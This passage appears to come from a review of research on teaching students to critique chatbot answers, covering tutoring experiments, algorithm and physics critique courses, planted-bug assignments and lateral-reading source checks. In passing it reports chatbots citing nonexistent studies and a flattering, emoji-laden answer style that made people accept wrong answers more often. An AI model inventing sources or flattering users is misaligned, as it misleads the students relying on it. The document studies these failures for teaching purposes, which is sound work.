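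Developers can shorten replies fairly reliably. *EduWild* took ten chatbots made by teachers and added software that checked each response against a list of common failures. American college students then used either the original or the modified chatbots. Replies that overloaded the student with information fell from 39.7% to 7.6%, and those that asked too many questions at once fell from 27.7% to 1.1%. The modified chatbots still skipped parts of the teacher's planned activity in 32.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the originals. These figures measure the chatbots' behaviour, not whether students learned more or noticed more errors.

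The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but it had mixed effects on learning. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make expressions of uncertainty more credible and keep learners working on the material when they stop using the chatbot. A student who stops using the chatbot avoids its mistakes but also misses its correct explanations, which she would then need to get from another source, such as the textbook.

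A phrase that accompanies every answer doesn't help a student tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong. If it always adds "I may be mistaken", an answer with that phrase still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it instead adds the phrase to 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones, an answer with the phrase has a 40% chance of being wrong (6 out of 15), and one without it has a chance of about 5% (4 out of 85). The student then knows which answers to check first, but she would miss four errors if she checked only those.

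Developers of such a chatbot would have to make its wording match its accuracy, and users would have to act on that wording. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues included a version that showed the AI's confidence only when the AI was unsure. People did not perform significantly better with this version than with an explanation alone.

### A tutor that responds to each mistake

Students make more mistakes in their schoolwork than a good chatbot does, and a chatbot can be designed around the students' mistakes instead of its own. Many AI tutors respond only when asked, so students can ask for the answer before trying a problem or ignore the tutor after getting the problem wrong. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports that in a two-year trial of the tutor Khanmigo in 18 middle schools, students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made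 errors.

Asher and colleagues built a tutor that responds to every mistake. They recruited online 400 American adults who could not write a simple equation for the fencing around a rectangular field. Participants attempted three practice problems and received one of four kinds of feedback after each: the correct equation, the equation with a general explanation, the same explanation with an LLM's comment on their particular error, or a conversation with an LLM tutor. The tutor had the correct equation but was instructed to withhold it and use questions to guide the participant to it.

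In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side of length *x* has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. A participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500, leaving out the whole side with the gate. The tutor first asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant answered 2*x* + 2*y*. When the participant removed the whole side again, the tutor asked whether the gate took up all of it. The participant corrected the equation to 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. If nobody had found the answer after six replies, the tutor gave it.

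| Feedback | Score on practised skills | Practice time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 6.8 min |
| General explanation | 48% | 6.8 min |
| Explanation and comment on the error | 42% | 7.3 min |
| LLM tutor | 54% | 13.3 min |

Participants corrected 131 of their 206 mistakes (64%) in conversation with the tutor. On a test straight afterwards, they scored about 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher on the practised skills than the two groups with explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). The tutor gave no advantage on a problem type that participants had not practised or on one that combined several skills.

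Adding an LLM's comment on a participant's own error to a general explanation did not measurably improve learning, though the general explanation may already have covered the problem. People who received explanations felt better prepared than those who saw only the correct answer, but did not score reliably higher.

The tutor took nearly twice as long as the other kinds of feedback, and the experiment cannot show whether people would have learned as much by spending the extra six minutes on more practice problems. It also did not test what happens when the tutor is wrong. The researchers gave the tutor the right equation for every problem, but a student usually cannot do that when she brings her own homework to a chatbot. If the chatbot has the wrong answer, its questions could lead her away from a correct one.

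Still, participants had to attempt the problem before getting help, so they could not simply ask for the solution, as most of the Turkish students with an ordinary chatbot did. A student who has attempted the problem also knows which step she was unsure of and can pay attention to that part of the tutor's reply.

### What the extra effort costs

In the American writing experiment, students who considered the suggestions selectively took about five minutes when they had to give reasons and two when they did not, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. Those who gave reasons accepted, on average, about one fewer flawed suggestion out of four. Avoiding one mistake is worth three extra minutes, but half of the suggestions were flawed. If only one in 20 were flawed and written reasons worked equally well, a student would have to justify about 83 suggestions to avoid one mistake, which would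 take an extra half hour. The practice in giving reasons might be worth that time in a writing course, but hardly in every assignment.

Students may also find ways to avoid the effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites a review of more than 100 studies that found people prefer to avoid mental effort across many kinds of task. Students who copied the same reason from one suggestion to the next met the requirement without doing much of the thinking it was meant to prompt. In the hint-writing course, the group that wrote first spent less than half as long on the task in the second week as in the first. They may have become quicker with practice or put less work into the first hint, which the researchers did not time separately.

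People who enjoy thinking hard may gain more from such steps than people who do not. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait with a short questionnaire. They counted an answer as fully correct if it gave both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the extra step raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high and from 3% to 6% among those who scored low, though the second increase could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier part of the task, finding the ingredient to remove. Tao and colleagues worry that differences in knowledge could create a similar gap, since a student who has read the literature is more likely to recognise an invented theory. They could not test this because the students took part anonymously.

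Extra effort does not always put people off. Participants with the LLM tutor found the session less frustrating than those who received explanations, even though it took nearly twice as long. Most of them eventually solved at least one problem they had first got wrong, and those who corrected more of their mistakes reported less frustration. Writing a reason for rejecting a suggestion offers no such reward unless someone tells the student whether the decision was right. A teacher could ask for reasons only on the two or three suggestions that would change an essay most, then discuss with the class which ones were flawed. This would take less time than a full log and give students more incentive to write their reasons carefully, but no experiment has yet compared the two approaches.

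## Course studies: what students learn from critiquing AI answers

Most of the experiments described so far took an hour or two and measured how people handled AI advice while they could see it. A course lasts a term and ends in an exam, so researchers can use it to test whether students who critique AI answers learn the subject as well as students who solve the problems themselves. Only one of the course studies below randomly assigned students to these two activities.

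### Grading ChatGPT in an algorithms course

In *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026) report on 220 students who took a third-year algorithms course at Purdue University in spring 2025. Each of the six homework assignments had four exercises, and everyone solved the first three. The fourth was a hard problem, which half of the students solved themselves while the other half gave it to ChatGPT-4o and graded the answer. The graders had to say whether the algorithm and its proof were correct and, if not, whether the mistake was minor or ruined the solution. The researchers had tested the hard problems beforehand and used only those that ChatGPT-4o consistently failed.

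The researchers randomly assigned whole study groups, so friends who did homework together stayed in the same condition. The two halves of the class swapped activities after the midterm exam.

| | Group A | Group B | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems before the midterm | 5.97 (graded AI) | 5.85 (solved) | 10 |
| Midterm exam | 60.7 | 61.8 | 101 |
| Hard problems after the midterm | 4.15 (solved) | 6.72 (graded AI) | 10 |
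| Final exam | 58.2 | 59.1 | 113 |

The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on either exam. The midterm is the cleaner comparison, because by then Group A had only graded the hard problems and Group B had only solved them. By the final, every student had done three assignments of each kind. The midterm results are compatible with the graders scoring anywhere from about 5 points lower than the solvers to about 3 points higher.

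The hard problem was worth only 10 of the 100 points on each assignment, and the graders still solved the other three exercises. The study is therefore some evidence that a course can replace a small part of its problem-solving with critique, but it does not show what would happen if a course replaced most of it.

Students earned higher marks on the hard problems when they graded answers than when they solved the problems themselves, but almost all of the difference came after the midterm. On the graph problem, for example, graders averaged 6.4 and solvers 3.0. The higher marks don't show that graders learned more, because a solver needed a correct algorithm, a proof and an analysis of the running time, while a grader needed a correct diagnosis. The later topics were also harder, which probably lowered solvers' marks more than graders'.

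Each exam included a question that required the same idea as one of the earlier hard problems. On the midterm question, the graders averaged 1.6 points out of 15 and the solvers 2.0, and at least half of each group scored zero. The question was so hard that students who had learned part of the idea from grading would rarely have got far enough to show it, so the scores are almost no evidence of what either activity taught. On the final, the question was easier, and graders averaged 5.4 and solvers 5.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

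In a survey after the final, 77% of the students said the modified homework had not changed how they studied. On average, they rated grading as neither helpful nor unhelpful.

### What a good critique of an algorithm says

One of the hard problems is to find the longest roller coaster that someone can build from spare parts. Each part is a string of pluses and minuses, where a plus climbs 1 foot and a minus drops 1 foot. The ride must start and end on the ground and never go below it, but it need not use every part. With the parts `++`, `--++` and `--`, the longest ride is `++--++--`, which climbs to 2 feet and returns to the ground twice. Starting with `--++` would take the ride 2 feet underground.

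Trying every order takes far too long, since 20 parts can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion ways. An efficient algorithm first sorts the parts into an order that works for any selection of them. It then goes through them in that order, recording in a two-dimensional table the longest ride found for each number of parts considered and each height at which a ride could end.

ChatGPT-4o failed to sort the parts, and many of its answers used a table with only one dimension. Without sorting, an algorithm given the list `--++`, `++`, `--` cannot start with the first part, so it skips it and finds only `++--`, of length 4. If a one-dimensional table stores only the longest ride so far, then for the list `++`, `+`, `--` it keeps `+++` and discards `++`. The last part then brings the ride down to 1 foot instead of the ground, and the algorithm never finds `++--`.

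A good critique of the missing sort might read:

> The algorithm processes the parts in the order they are listed. If the list is `--++`, `++`, `--`, it skips the first part and returns 4. But `++--++--` is a valid ride of length 8. This is a major error, because the proof assumes the listed order allows the longest ride.

A student writing a weak critique might say that the algorithm misses some cases and the proof is not rigorous. The student could write this without reading the solution, because it is true of almost any wrong one.

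The official answer needs checking too. Dickey and colleagues describe sorting the parts by the lowest height each one reaches. Taken literally, this fails for `+++`, `--` and `---++`, whose lowest points are 0, −2 and −3. In that order the ride climbs to 3 feet, drops to 1 and then goes underground. Yet `+++---++--` is a valid ride of length 10. Parts that end lower than they start have to come after all the others, starting with those that climb most after their lowest point. A student who corrected ChatGPT's answer by copying the one-sentence description would replace one wrong algorithm with another, unless she tested it on a few small cases.

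### Critiquing physics solutions

*Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026) compared students who practised solving a problem with students who critiqued an AI solution using a list of things to look for, which the Purdue graders did not have. The study involved 24 groups of three in an introductory physics lab. Fifteen groups spent about half an hour solving a problem about a sphere rolling down a slope. The other nine spent that time critiquing an AI solution to the same problem, using 15 questions about the description of the situation, the choice of physics and how the solution applied it, the mathematics, and the order of the reasoning.

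All the groups then judged an answer by o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, to a harder problem about a small sphere rolling inside a spinning bowl. They had to decide how well the answer predicted the sphere's height over time. The model had set up most of the physics but skipped the numerical calculation that would have produced the height curve, and gave only a rough description.

Many of the groups that had practised solving gave the answer high marks because it looked polished. Several others distrusted it because of their own misconceptions about physics. Several of the groups that had practised critique noticed the missing calculation, and some complained that the solution never clearly defined a symbol.

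This evidence is weak because the researchers assigned whole lab sections to each activity and describe patterns without counting how many groups showed them. The practice questions also covered the same five areas that the experts used to judge the AI's answer, so they were likely to help at least a little. Still, the solving groups' results give teachers reason to doubt that anyone who can solve a similar problem can also judge a solution.

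In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) report what students did with AI solutions that were all correct. Twenty trainee physics teachers first wrote down three features they would look at in a classmate's solution. They then worked in small groups on a problem about the electric field beside a charged rod, and eight of them solved it at least partly. Finally, each student asked a chatbot to solve the problem and read the reply once.

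None of the students accepted the solution straight away. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check one or two points, and four did not accept it. Those who had solved the problem looked at signs, units and the logic of the method. Those who had not solved it mostly got lost in the integrals. One student complained that "there are steps it skips that seem important to me".

The students' caution was reasonable, but the study cannot show whether they would have caught a wrong solution, because they never saw one. They had also just spent an hour and a half thinking about criteria and struggling with the problem, and they might have been less careful at home with a deadline.

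A student who cannot do the integral can still test the result. At a distance *d* from the end of a rod with length *L* and charge *Q*, the part of the field that points directly away from the rod is *kQ*/(*d*√(*d*² + *L*²)), where *k* is a constant. From far away the rod looks like a point, and the formula does become *kQ*/*d*², the field of a point charge. The wrong formula *kQ*/(*d*² + *L*²) also passes this check, so students need a second one. If the rod has a fixed charge on each metre, the wrong formula gives a field that fades to zero as the rod grows very long, but adding charge of the same sign should never weaken this part of the field. The class activity asked students to work through both cases.

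### When the AI is right and the student still does not understand

A correct AI solution can also leave students too sure of themselves. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) describes a lesson for physics students at Virginia Tech. The students used a chatbot of their choice to learn about the Doppler effect, the change in pitch when a listener and a source of sound move towards or away from each other. They then solved a problem about a moving listener. Nearly all got it right, and most rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10.

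The next problem had a moving source instead, and students could use only their notes. Most got it wrong, and the instructors noticed that many seemed confident in their wrong answers. In the discussion afterwards, students often did not see their mistake until someone explained how the two situations differ.

The study had no comparison group that learned the topic from a textbook or a teacher, and students taught that way might also have failed the second problem. But the lesson seems to have changed how students saw help from an LLM. The share who agreed that it can leave them with a false sense of confidence rose from 58% to 88%. Fewer students answered the second survey (42, down from 53), so some of the change may be due to who responded.

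### Courses that use AI mistakes throughout

In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes*, Hosseini (2026) describes redesigning an online database course so that students worked with flawed AI output every week. They learned prompting techniques, diagnosed bad output and gradually improved an AI-designed database for Santa's workshop. Some of the bad output broke referential integrity, the rule that a record can refer only to records that exist. For instance, a database breaks this rule if it lists a child's order for a toy that is missing from the table of toys.

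The thirteen students in the course answered the same seven multiple-choice questions about databases at the start and again during their exams. The average score rose from 4.25 to 6.83. Any competent database course should produce a large gain, and these students had also seen the questions before. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much the AI mistakes contributed. One student's scores are probably missing, because twelve whole-number scores can average 4.25 but thirteen cannot.

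Students in an AI literacy course ran their own tests for the midterm and found that chatbots could give correct answers with invalid reasoning (*From Understanding to Creation*, 2026). An old classroom example of such reasoning is "canceling" the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is correct. Anyone who checks only the answer will miss the mistake and may use the method again on a fraction where it fails.

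In the next assignment, 70% of the students' submissions distinguished between fluent and correct output, and 55% included systematic tests, such as changing one part of a prompt at a time. The students had evidently understood the lesson, but these percentages don't measure whether they became better at judging new answers.

### A critique assignment, step by step

The Purdue students did not have to correct ChatGPT's solution. Dickey and colleagues suggest that future assignments ask students for more, including the first invalid step, a counterexample and a corrected argument. An assignment based on these suggestions and the physics activities could have six steps.

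The AI answer in this example is invented. An ambulance drives at 34 metres per second towards a woman standing still. Its siren has a frequency of 500 Hz, and sound travels at 340 metres per second. What frequency does she hear?

| Line | AI solution |
|---|---|
| 1 | The ambulance and the listener approach each other at 34 m/s. |
| 2 | Only the relative speed matters, so the listener can be treated as the one moving. |
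| 3 | She meets the sound waves at 340 + 34 = 374 m/s. |
| 4 | The frequency she hears is 500 × 374/340 = 550 Hz. |

1. Attempt the problem for ten minutes without AI. An unfinished attempt is fine if the student marks where she got stuck.
2. State the criteria before seeing the AI's answer. Here the frequency should be above 500 Hz, the solution should make clear who is moving through the air, and the formula should give sensible results at extreme speeds.
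3. Find the first invalid step. It is line 2, and the rest follows from it.
4. Explain the mistake. Sound travels at a fixed speed through the air, so it matters whether the source or the listener is moving through the air. A moving ambulance squeezes the waves closer together. A moving listener leaves them as they are and meets them more often.
5. Repair the solution. In one second the siren sends 500 waves into a stretch of 340 − 34 = 306 metres, so each wave is 0.612 metres long. They reach the listener at 340 metres per second, which makes about 556 Hz.
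6. Verify the repair. If the ambulance drove at almost the speed of sound, the waves would pile up in front of it and the frequency would become enormous. The repaired method predicts this, while the AI's formula would give a little under 1,000 Hz. The student should then compare her answer with the textbook.

The AI's answer is only 1% too low and passes the first criterion, so a glance at the result would not expose it.

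Some of the solutions a teacher hands out should be correct, and students should be able to earn full marks for saying so and explaining why. If every solution contains a mistake, students learn to object to something every time. For beginners, the teacher can mark the error in advance, as in the research on erroneous examples. The teacher also has to go through the right solution at the end, because some students will have "corrected" a valid step based on a misconception, as some of the lab groups probably would have.

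Researchers have not tested the whole sequence. The charged-rod activity took two and a half hours even without a repair step, so a class could do all of it properly only a few times a term.

### Shorter classroom versions

A demonstration of AI errors can take five minutes. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes one from a training day for teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina. Amanda Bickerstaff, who runs the training organisation AI for Education, asked an AI tool to "create a map of the world". The tool labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and put a country called "Africa" where Libya should be. The audience gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff recommended the exercise to anyone who wants to keep children from trusting these tools too much.

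The map works as a demonstration because everybody can see what is wrong with it, but for the same reason it gives students no practice with errors that look right. Students also learn little from a misspelled map about how well a chatbot explains photosynthesis, and a class would be wrong to conclude from it that "AI is stupid." Charleston's course for students also has an example closer to schoolwork, in which a chatbot helping with a research paper makes up studies.

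At the University of Toronto, Safieh Moghaddam uses an exercise called *Spot the Error* with 50 linguistics students. It takes up most of a class. She asks a chatbot a question from the course, such as whether there is a critical period for learning a second language, and keeps an answer that is partly right and partly wrong.

| Stage | Time | What students do |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3–5 min | Underline anything that seems wrong, vague or unsupported and note which course concept it conflicts with |
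| In twos or threes | 10–15 min | Decide whether each point is wrong, unclear or acceptable, name the type of problem, and choose the three to five most important |
| Whole class | 10–15 min | Explain one major error per group and offer a better version |
| Afterwards | 200–300 words | Reflect on one surprising error and on how a course concept helped |

The group stage seems particularly useful, because a student who underlined a correct sentence has to defend her choice to someone who may know better. Ranking the errors also keeps the class from spending its time on wording.

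In some activities in the University at Albany's *Help students be critical of AI*, students don't know at first that an AI wrote the text. A journalism class scores two article outlines from 0 to 10 and gives five reasons before the teacher reveals that an AI wrote one of them. This makes students judge the outlines by the standards of the course instead of by what they think of AI. According to the guide, many students will probably find the AI's work lacking, and a preference for it may be a sign that they have misunderstood the assignment. With a current model, they may prefer the AI's outline because it is better, and the teacher should be ready to say so.

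### What happens to these tasks as AI improves

Teachers who rely on AI mistakes are running out of them. ChatGPT-4o failed the roller-coaster problem in early 2025. By September 2026, researchers were using a benchmark called *TCSAlgBench* (2026) to test models on proofs from research papers about algorithms, and the best models are unlikely to fail a third-year homework problem. The map demonstration is becoming unreliable too. The software developer Meow Apps found that an image model from August 2025 turned the place names on a map into squiggles, but in a later test a model from February 2026 labelled its map correctly. Bad maps still turn up. In August 2026, readers of Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* picked apart an AI-made map of Africa, and one remarked that the second mistake was that nobody had checked it.

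Having each student generate her own AI answer will not supply enough errors either. If a chatbot gets 2 answers in 100 wrong and 30 students each ask it a different question, there is a 55% chance that every answer is right and the class has nothing to correct.

*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) summarises an online workshop in July 2026 where computing teachers discussed this problem. One suggestion was to ask the AI for flawed work. The physics study with o4-mini suggests another way to get it, which is to leave something out of the question. The model solved the bowl problem correctly when the question said that the small sphere started at the rim, but made numerical errors when those words were missing.

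*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a lab assignment at the University of Auckland in which 917 beginners wrote prompts for an AI that produced C programs. When a program passed the hidden tests, the assignment's software usually replaced it with a version with one small bug, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one. Students could rarely finish by prompting alone, so they had to read the code.

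| | First faulty program had a planted bug | First faulty program had an unplanned mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code | 68% | 45% |
| Student wrote a new prompt | 31% | 52% |
| Next attempt succeeded | 90% | 51% |

The unplanned mistakes often came from unclear prompts, and students had to work out what they had failed to specify. The planted bugs were easier to repair, partly because the rest of the program was already correct. Half of the students who edited their first planted bug changed four characters or fewer. The software reported every failed test, and the teachers had warned students that the AI was likely to make mistakes, so they practised finding a bug they knew was there. This is easier than noticing that something is wrong. The study had no exam or comparison group to show what students learned.

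Planting errors doesn't stop students from having another AI write the critique. One teacher at the July workshop had asked students for transcripts of their evaluations, and the students had an AI produce those too. Participants therefore favoured moving critique into the classroom, through debates, presentations and whiteboard exams. They disagreed about when to start. Some thought students have to learn programming before they can criticise programs, much as a music critic needs some theory. Others would give beginners code that is too hard for them to judge, so that they fail and see why they need the fundamentals. The research on erroneous examples favours the first view, at least when nobody points out the errors.

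Students can also criticise an answer that contains no false statement. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney recorded 962 exchanges with AI. The students reported stepping in 172 times to change, question or reject the AI's output. In 74% of these cases the output did not suit the task, for example because it was too general, too complicated or outside the scope of the project. Only 17% involved an error of fact, logic or format. A student designing an app for a small food bank, for instance, might get a sensible list of app features that is mostly useless to a food bank because it includes things like loyalty points and payments in six currencies.

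Beginners cannot report errors that they don't recognise, so the 17% does not measure how often the AI was wrong. The course also dealt mainly with requirements and design, where questions of suitability are common. An algebra course would raise fewer of them.

An AI can also miss what a fact means. In a seminar described in Times Higher Education, students compare AI interpretations of interviews with Holocaust survivors against the video recordings. In one interview, a survivor speaks of meeting her brother in Auschwitz. The AI, which had only the transcript, interpreted the reunion as a comfort. A student who had watched the video knew that the woman had seen her brother on his way to the gas chambers. This kind of critique requires students to have studied something the AI has not seen, and better models will not necessarily make it obsolete. But it is harder to mark than an algorithm,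 because teachers may disagree about what a passage means.

For subjects like algebra and mechanics, the Virginia Tech lesson offers a task that works even when the AI makes no mistakes. Students explain why each step of a correct solution is valid, then solve a version of the problem with one condition changed, without the AI. If they fail, as most of the Virginia Tech students did, they discover a gap in their own understanding.

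## Studies of source checking: testing a chatbot's claims elsewhere

A student can test a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, or a physics formula by trying an extreme case. She can't test a claim about who fired the first shot of the American Revolution in these ways. For claims like that, she has to consult other sources, and researchers were studying how people do this on the web long before students had chatbots.

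### What fact-checkers do differently

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who study how people judge information, watched professional fact-checkers, historians and university students evaluate unfamiliar websites. One article, on minimumwage.com, argued that high wages in Denmark lead to more expensive fast food and fewer jobs. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, a group run by Rick Berman, a public relations executive who has worked for the restaurant industry. Breakstone gives the results in *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI*.

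| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach the institute | 51 seconds | 220 seconds | 318 seconds |
| Share who found Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find Berman, among those who did | 205 seconds | 361 seconds | 419 seconds |

The historians and students tended to read down the page closely, while the fact-checkers soon left it and searched in new browser tabs for whoever was behind it. Wineburg and McGrew called this lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about its claims and origin. Close reading would not have helped much here. The article's main figure, that a Big Mac cost 17% more in Denmark than in the United States, came from a New York Times story, and the page did not make clear who had chosen that figure or why.

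Caulfield and Wineburg, in *Learning to Verify*, teach source checking as four steps, abbreviated SIFT: stop and ask what you know about the claim and its source, investigate the source, find other coverage, and trace the claim to its original context. Their example is a video of two climate protesters throwing soup at van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. The video had 40 million views within a day. Viewers who looked for other coverage could learn that the painting was behind glass and unharmed.

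Instead of checking a claim elsewhere, many people ask whether it seems plausible, which works badly on subjects they don't know. In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, an opinion article for Education Week, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) describe asking a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington. It answered that an unknown British soldier fired first and that two or three British soldiers died. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier was killed, but neither mistake sounds odd to someone who has not studied the battle. Wineburg and Ziv therefore object to the common advice to be wary of anything that "sounds fishy", since students are in school because they don't yet know much.

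In lateral reading, a student routinely checks a claim against other sources, even when she doesn't suspect it is wrong. If she finds a contradiction, she then has a reason to doubt the claim.

Few students check a claim against other sources without instruction. Wineburg's research group showed 3,446 American high school students an anonymous Facebook video and asked whether it was strong evidence of voter fraud in the 2016 Democratic primary. More than half thought so, and only three discovered that the video came from Russia. Universities have often taught the less useful habit of close reading. Ziv and Bene, in *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age*, examined the advice on the websites of 50 randomly chosen American institutions and found that nearly all recommended it.

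### Classroom trials

The Digital Polarization Initiative taught lateral reading at eleven American colleges and universities. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports the results from one of them, where 230 first-year students were taking a civics course. Four instructors each taught the new lessons to some of their classes and the usual course to others. The 136 students in the new lessons spent three class sessions learning to look for trusted coverage, find originals and investigate sources. They practised on material about immigration for three more sessions and had three homework assignments.

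Before and after the lessons, all the students judged four pieces of online content and explained their ratings. The table shows how many both looked elsewhere and judged correctly.

| Content | New lessons, before | New lessons, after | Usual course, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1.5% | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Claim by a group with an interest in the issue | 1.5% | 14.2% | 1.2% |
| Scientific or medical claim | 2.2% | 24.3% | 0% |
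| True or false news story | 2.2% | 43.7% | 1.1% |

The lessons made a large difference, but the students who took them still succeeded on only about one problem in four, and 39% succeeded on none. The test came about two weeks after the last practice session, so it does not show whether the habit lasted.

The scoring may also have favoured the new lessons. Students got credit for a search only if they mentioned it in their explanation, and those who had just spent six sessions on searching knew to mention it. Some of the judgements were also easy to get right. For a tweet about gun owners by the campaign group MoveOn, the scorers accepted low, moderate or high trust as correct.

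Students' self-reports were a poor guide to their behaviour. Before the lessons, they reported checking information in these ways between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% did so successfully on at least one of the four problems.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons on judging sources. The 14 studies of lateral reading, which means checking a source by looking at other sites, showed an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations, the largest of the four approaches compared. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly show anything from a moderate loss (−0.34) to a very large gain (1.44). Across all four approaches, the lessons improved how students searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29).

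One reason may be that lateral reading covers two different tasks: judging whether a source is credible and checking whether a particular claim is accurate. In *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), McGrew and Elizabeth Reynolds studied how students reasoned about both in lessons that presented them as lateral reading. They conclude that the tasks involve different kinds of reasoning and that teachers should teach them separately. In the minimum wage example, finding out about Berman gives a reader reason to expect a one-sided selection of facts, but she still has to look up the price of a Big Mac to find out whether the article has it right. The study analysed students' discussions, so whether separate lessons improve checking remains to be tested.

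### What changes with a chatbot

Caulfield and Wineburg advise that when a student checks a simple claim on the web, it is often enough to find that the source is trustworthy on the subject. A chatbot's answer, however, has no author whose record she can look up. From the company's reputation she can learn at most how often the chatbot is right on average, which is little help in judging a particular claim.

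Many chatbots now link to web pages that students can investigate, but the links themselves also need checking. Digital Inquiry Group (2025), which grew out of Wineburg's research at Stanford, warns that chatbots cite articles that do not exist and studies that found the opposite of what the chatbot claims. Even official reports have included invented references.

Students may not notice that sources are missing. In a pilot study, the Digital Inquiry Group asked students to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited none. One student said, "It touches on everything you could think of to ask," and another wrote that it "gave a detailed response". Wineburg and Ziv (2025) quote these remarks in an opinion article, *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, but do not say how many students took part or how many answered like this, so the remarks cannot show how common the mistake is. In another opinion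 article, *Think Your Students Know More About AI Than You Do?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2026) warn teachers not to assume that students understand AI better than teachers do.

The group is now trying out lessons in which students prompt chatbots to cite expert sources instead of Reddit threads and random blogs. Caulfield has also shown that asking a chatbot for the evidence for and against a claim can produce a better answer than asking whether the claim is true. Students still have to check the additional material these prompts produce. In their 2024 article, Wineburg and Ziv recommended comparing chatbot answers with Wikipedia, which requires sources and keeps a public record of its editors' disagreements. This comparison is sensible for the Battle of Lexington, though Wikipedia can also mislead.

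The students in Brodsky's study practised on photographs, posts and articles. It is still unclear how well such lessons carry over to chatbot answers.

### When web search is one click away

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people check a chatbot's answers when checking is easy. They gave 199 adults six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from GPT-4.1 already on the screen. Three answers were right, three were wrong, and all six had working links. A button below opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

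Roughly half of the participants saw plain answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!"

Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. For every one of the six questions, 82 people opened at least one ordinary website, while 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere but more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. People looked elsewhere more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. But they checked right answers about as often as wrong ones, so their sense of when to check did not help them pick out the wrong answers.

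Visiting more websites didn't make people more accurate either. This is weaker evidence against lateral reading than it seems, because the researchers chose questions on which websites conflict. They used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so anyone looking for one page that agreed with the chatbot could easily find it. Yazan and colleagues think many participants stopped at one such page. They also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Fact-checkers reduce this risk by looking over the search results before they click on one.

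When the chatbot was wrong, people who knew more about AI terms and tools did better, even though they did not check more often. Perhaps they were better at weighing what they found. People who felt familiar with the topic did worse, which again suggests that feeling that one knows a subject is a bad reason to skip a check.

The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated increase for right answers was almost as large but just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more in general. It had no clear effect on accuracy or on how often people checked. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained how they had decided what to trust, and four of those saw its cheerfulness as a reason to trust it less.

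The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people would have done better with web search alone. Many people also dropped out when they learned they had to install the tracking extension, and those who stayed may not be typical.

### One citation checked from start to finish

One of the six questions was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. GPT-4.1 wrongly answered Asian elephants. Yazan and colleagues trace the mistake to websites that describe a 2006 study of elephants as the first of its kind. A student could check the claim against that study in four steps.

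1. Does the source exist? A search for the year and the subject leads to *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, by Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss, on the website of the journal *PNAS*. The student should open the article there instead of relying on anyone's summary.
2. Does it support the claim? It reports that an elephant used a mirror to touch a mark on its own head. But the abstract also mentions the recent discovery of the same ability in dolphins. The elephants were therefore not the first.
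3. Is it a good source? *PNAS* is a respected scientific journal, and Reiss had worked on the dolphin study too, so she knew which came first. The article is weaker evidence about elephants in general, because the researchers tested three and only one passed the test with the mark.
4. Do independent sources agree? Reiss and Lori Marino published the dolphin study in 2001. Since the two articles share an author, the student should also look for an account by somebody else. She may come across magpies, which some AI summaries, Reddit posts and Wikipedia support, according to Yazan and colleagues. The magpie study dates from 2008, which rules them out.

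The experiment's answer key lists bottlenose dolphins as the correct answer. A persistent student might also find a 1981 article reporting that Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner had trained pigeons to peck at spots on their bodies that they could see only in a mirror. Most researchers do not count this as self-recognition, because the birds had been taught the separate parts of the behaviour. The student could write in an essay that dolphins were the first to show this behaviour without such training.

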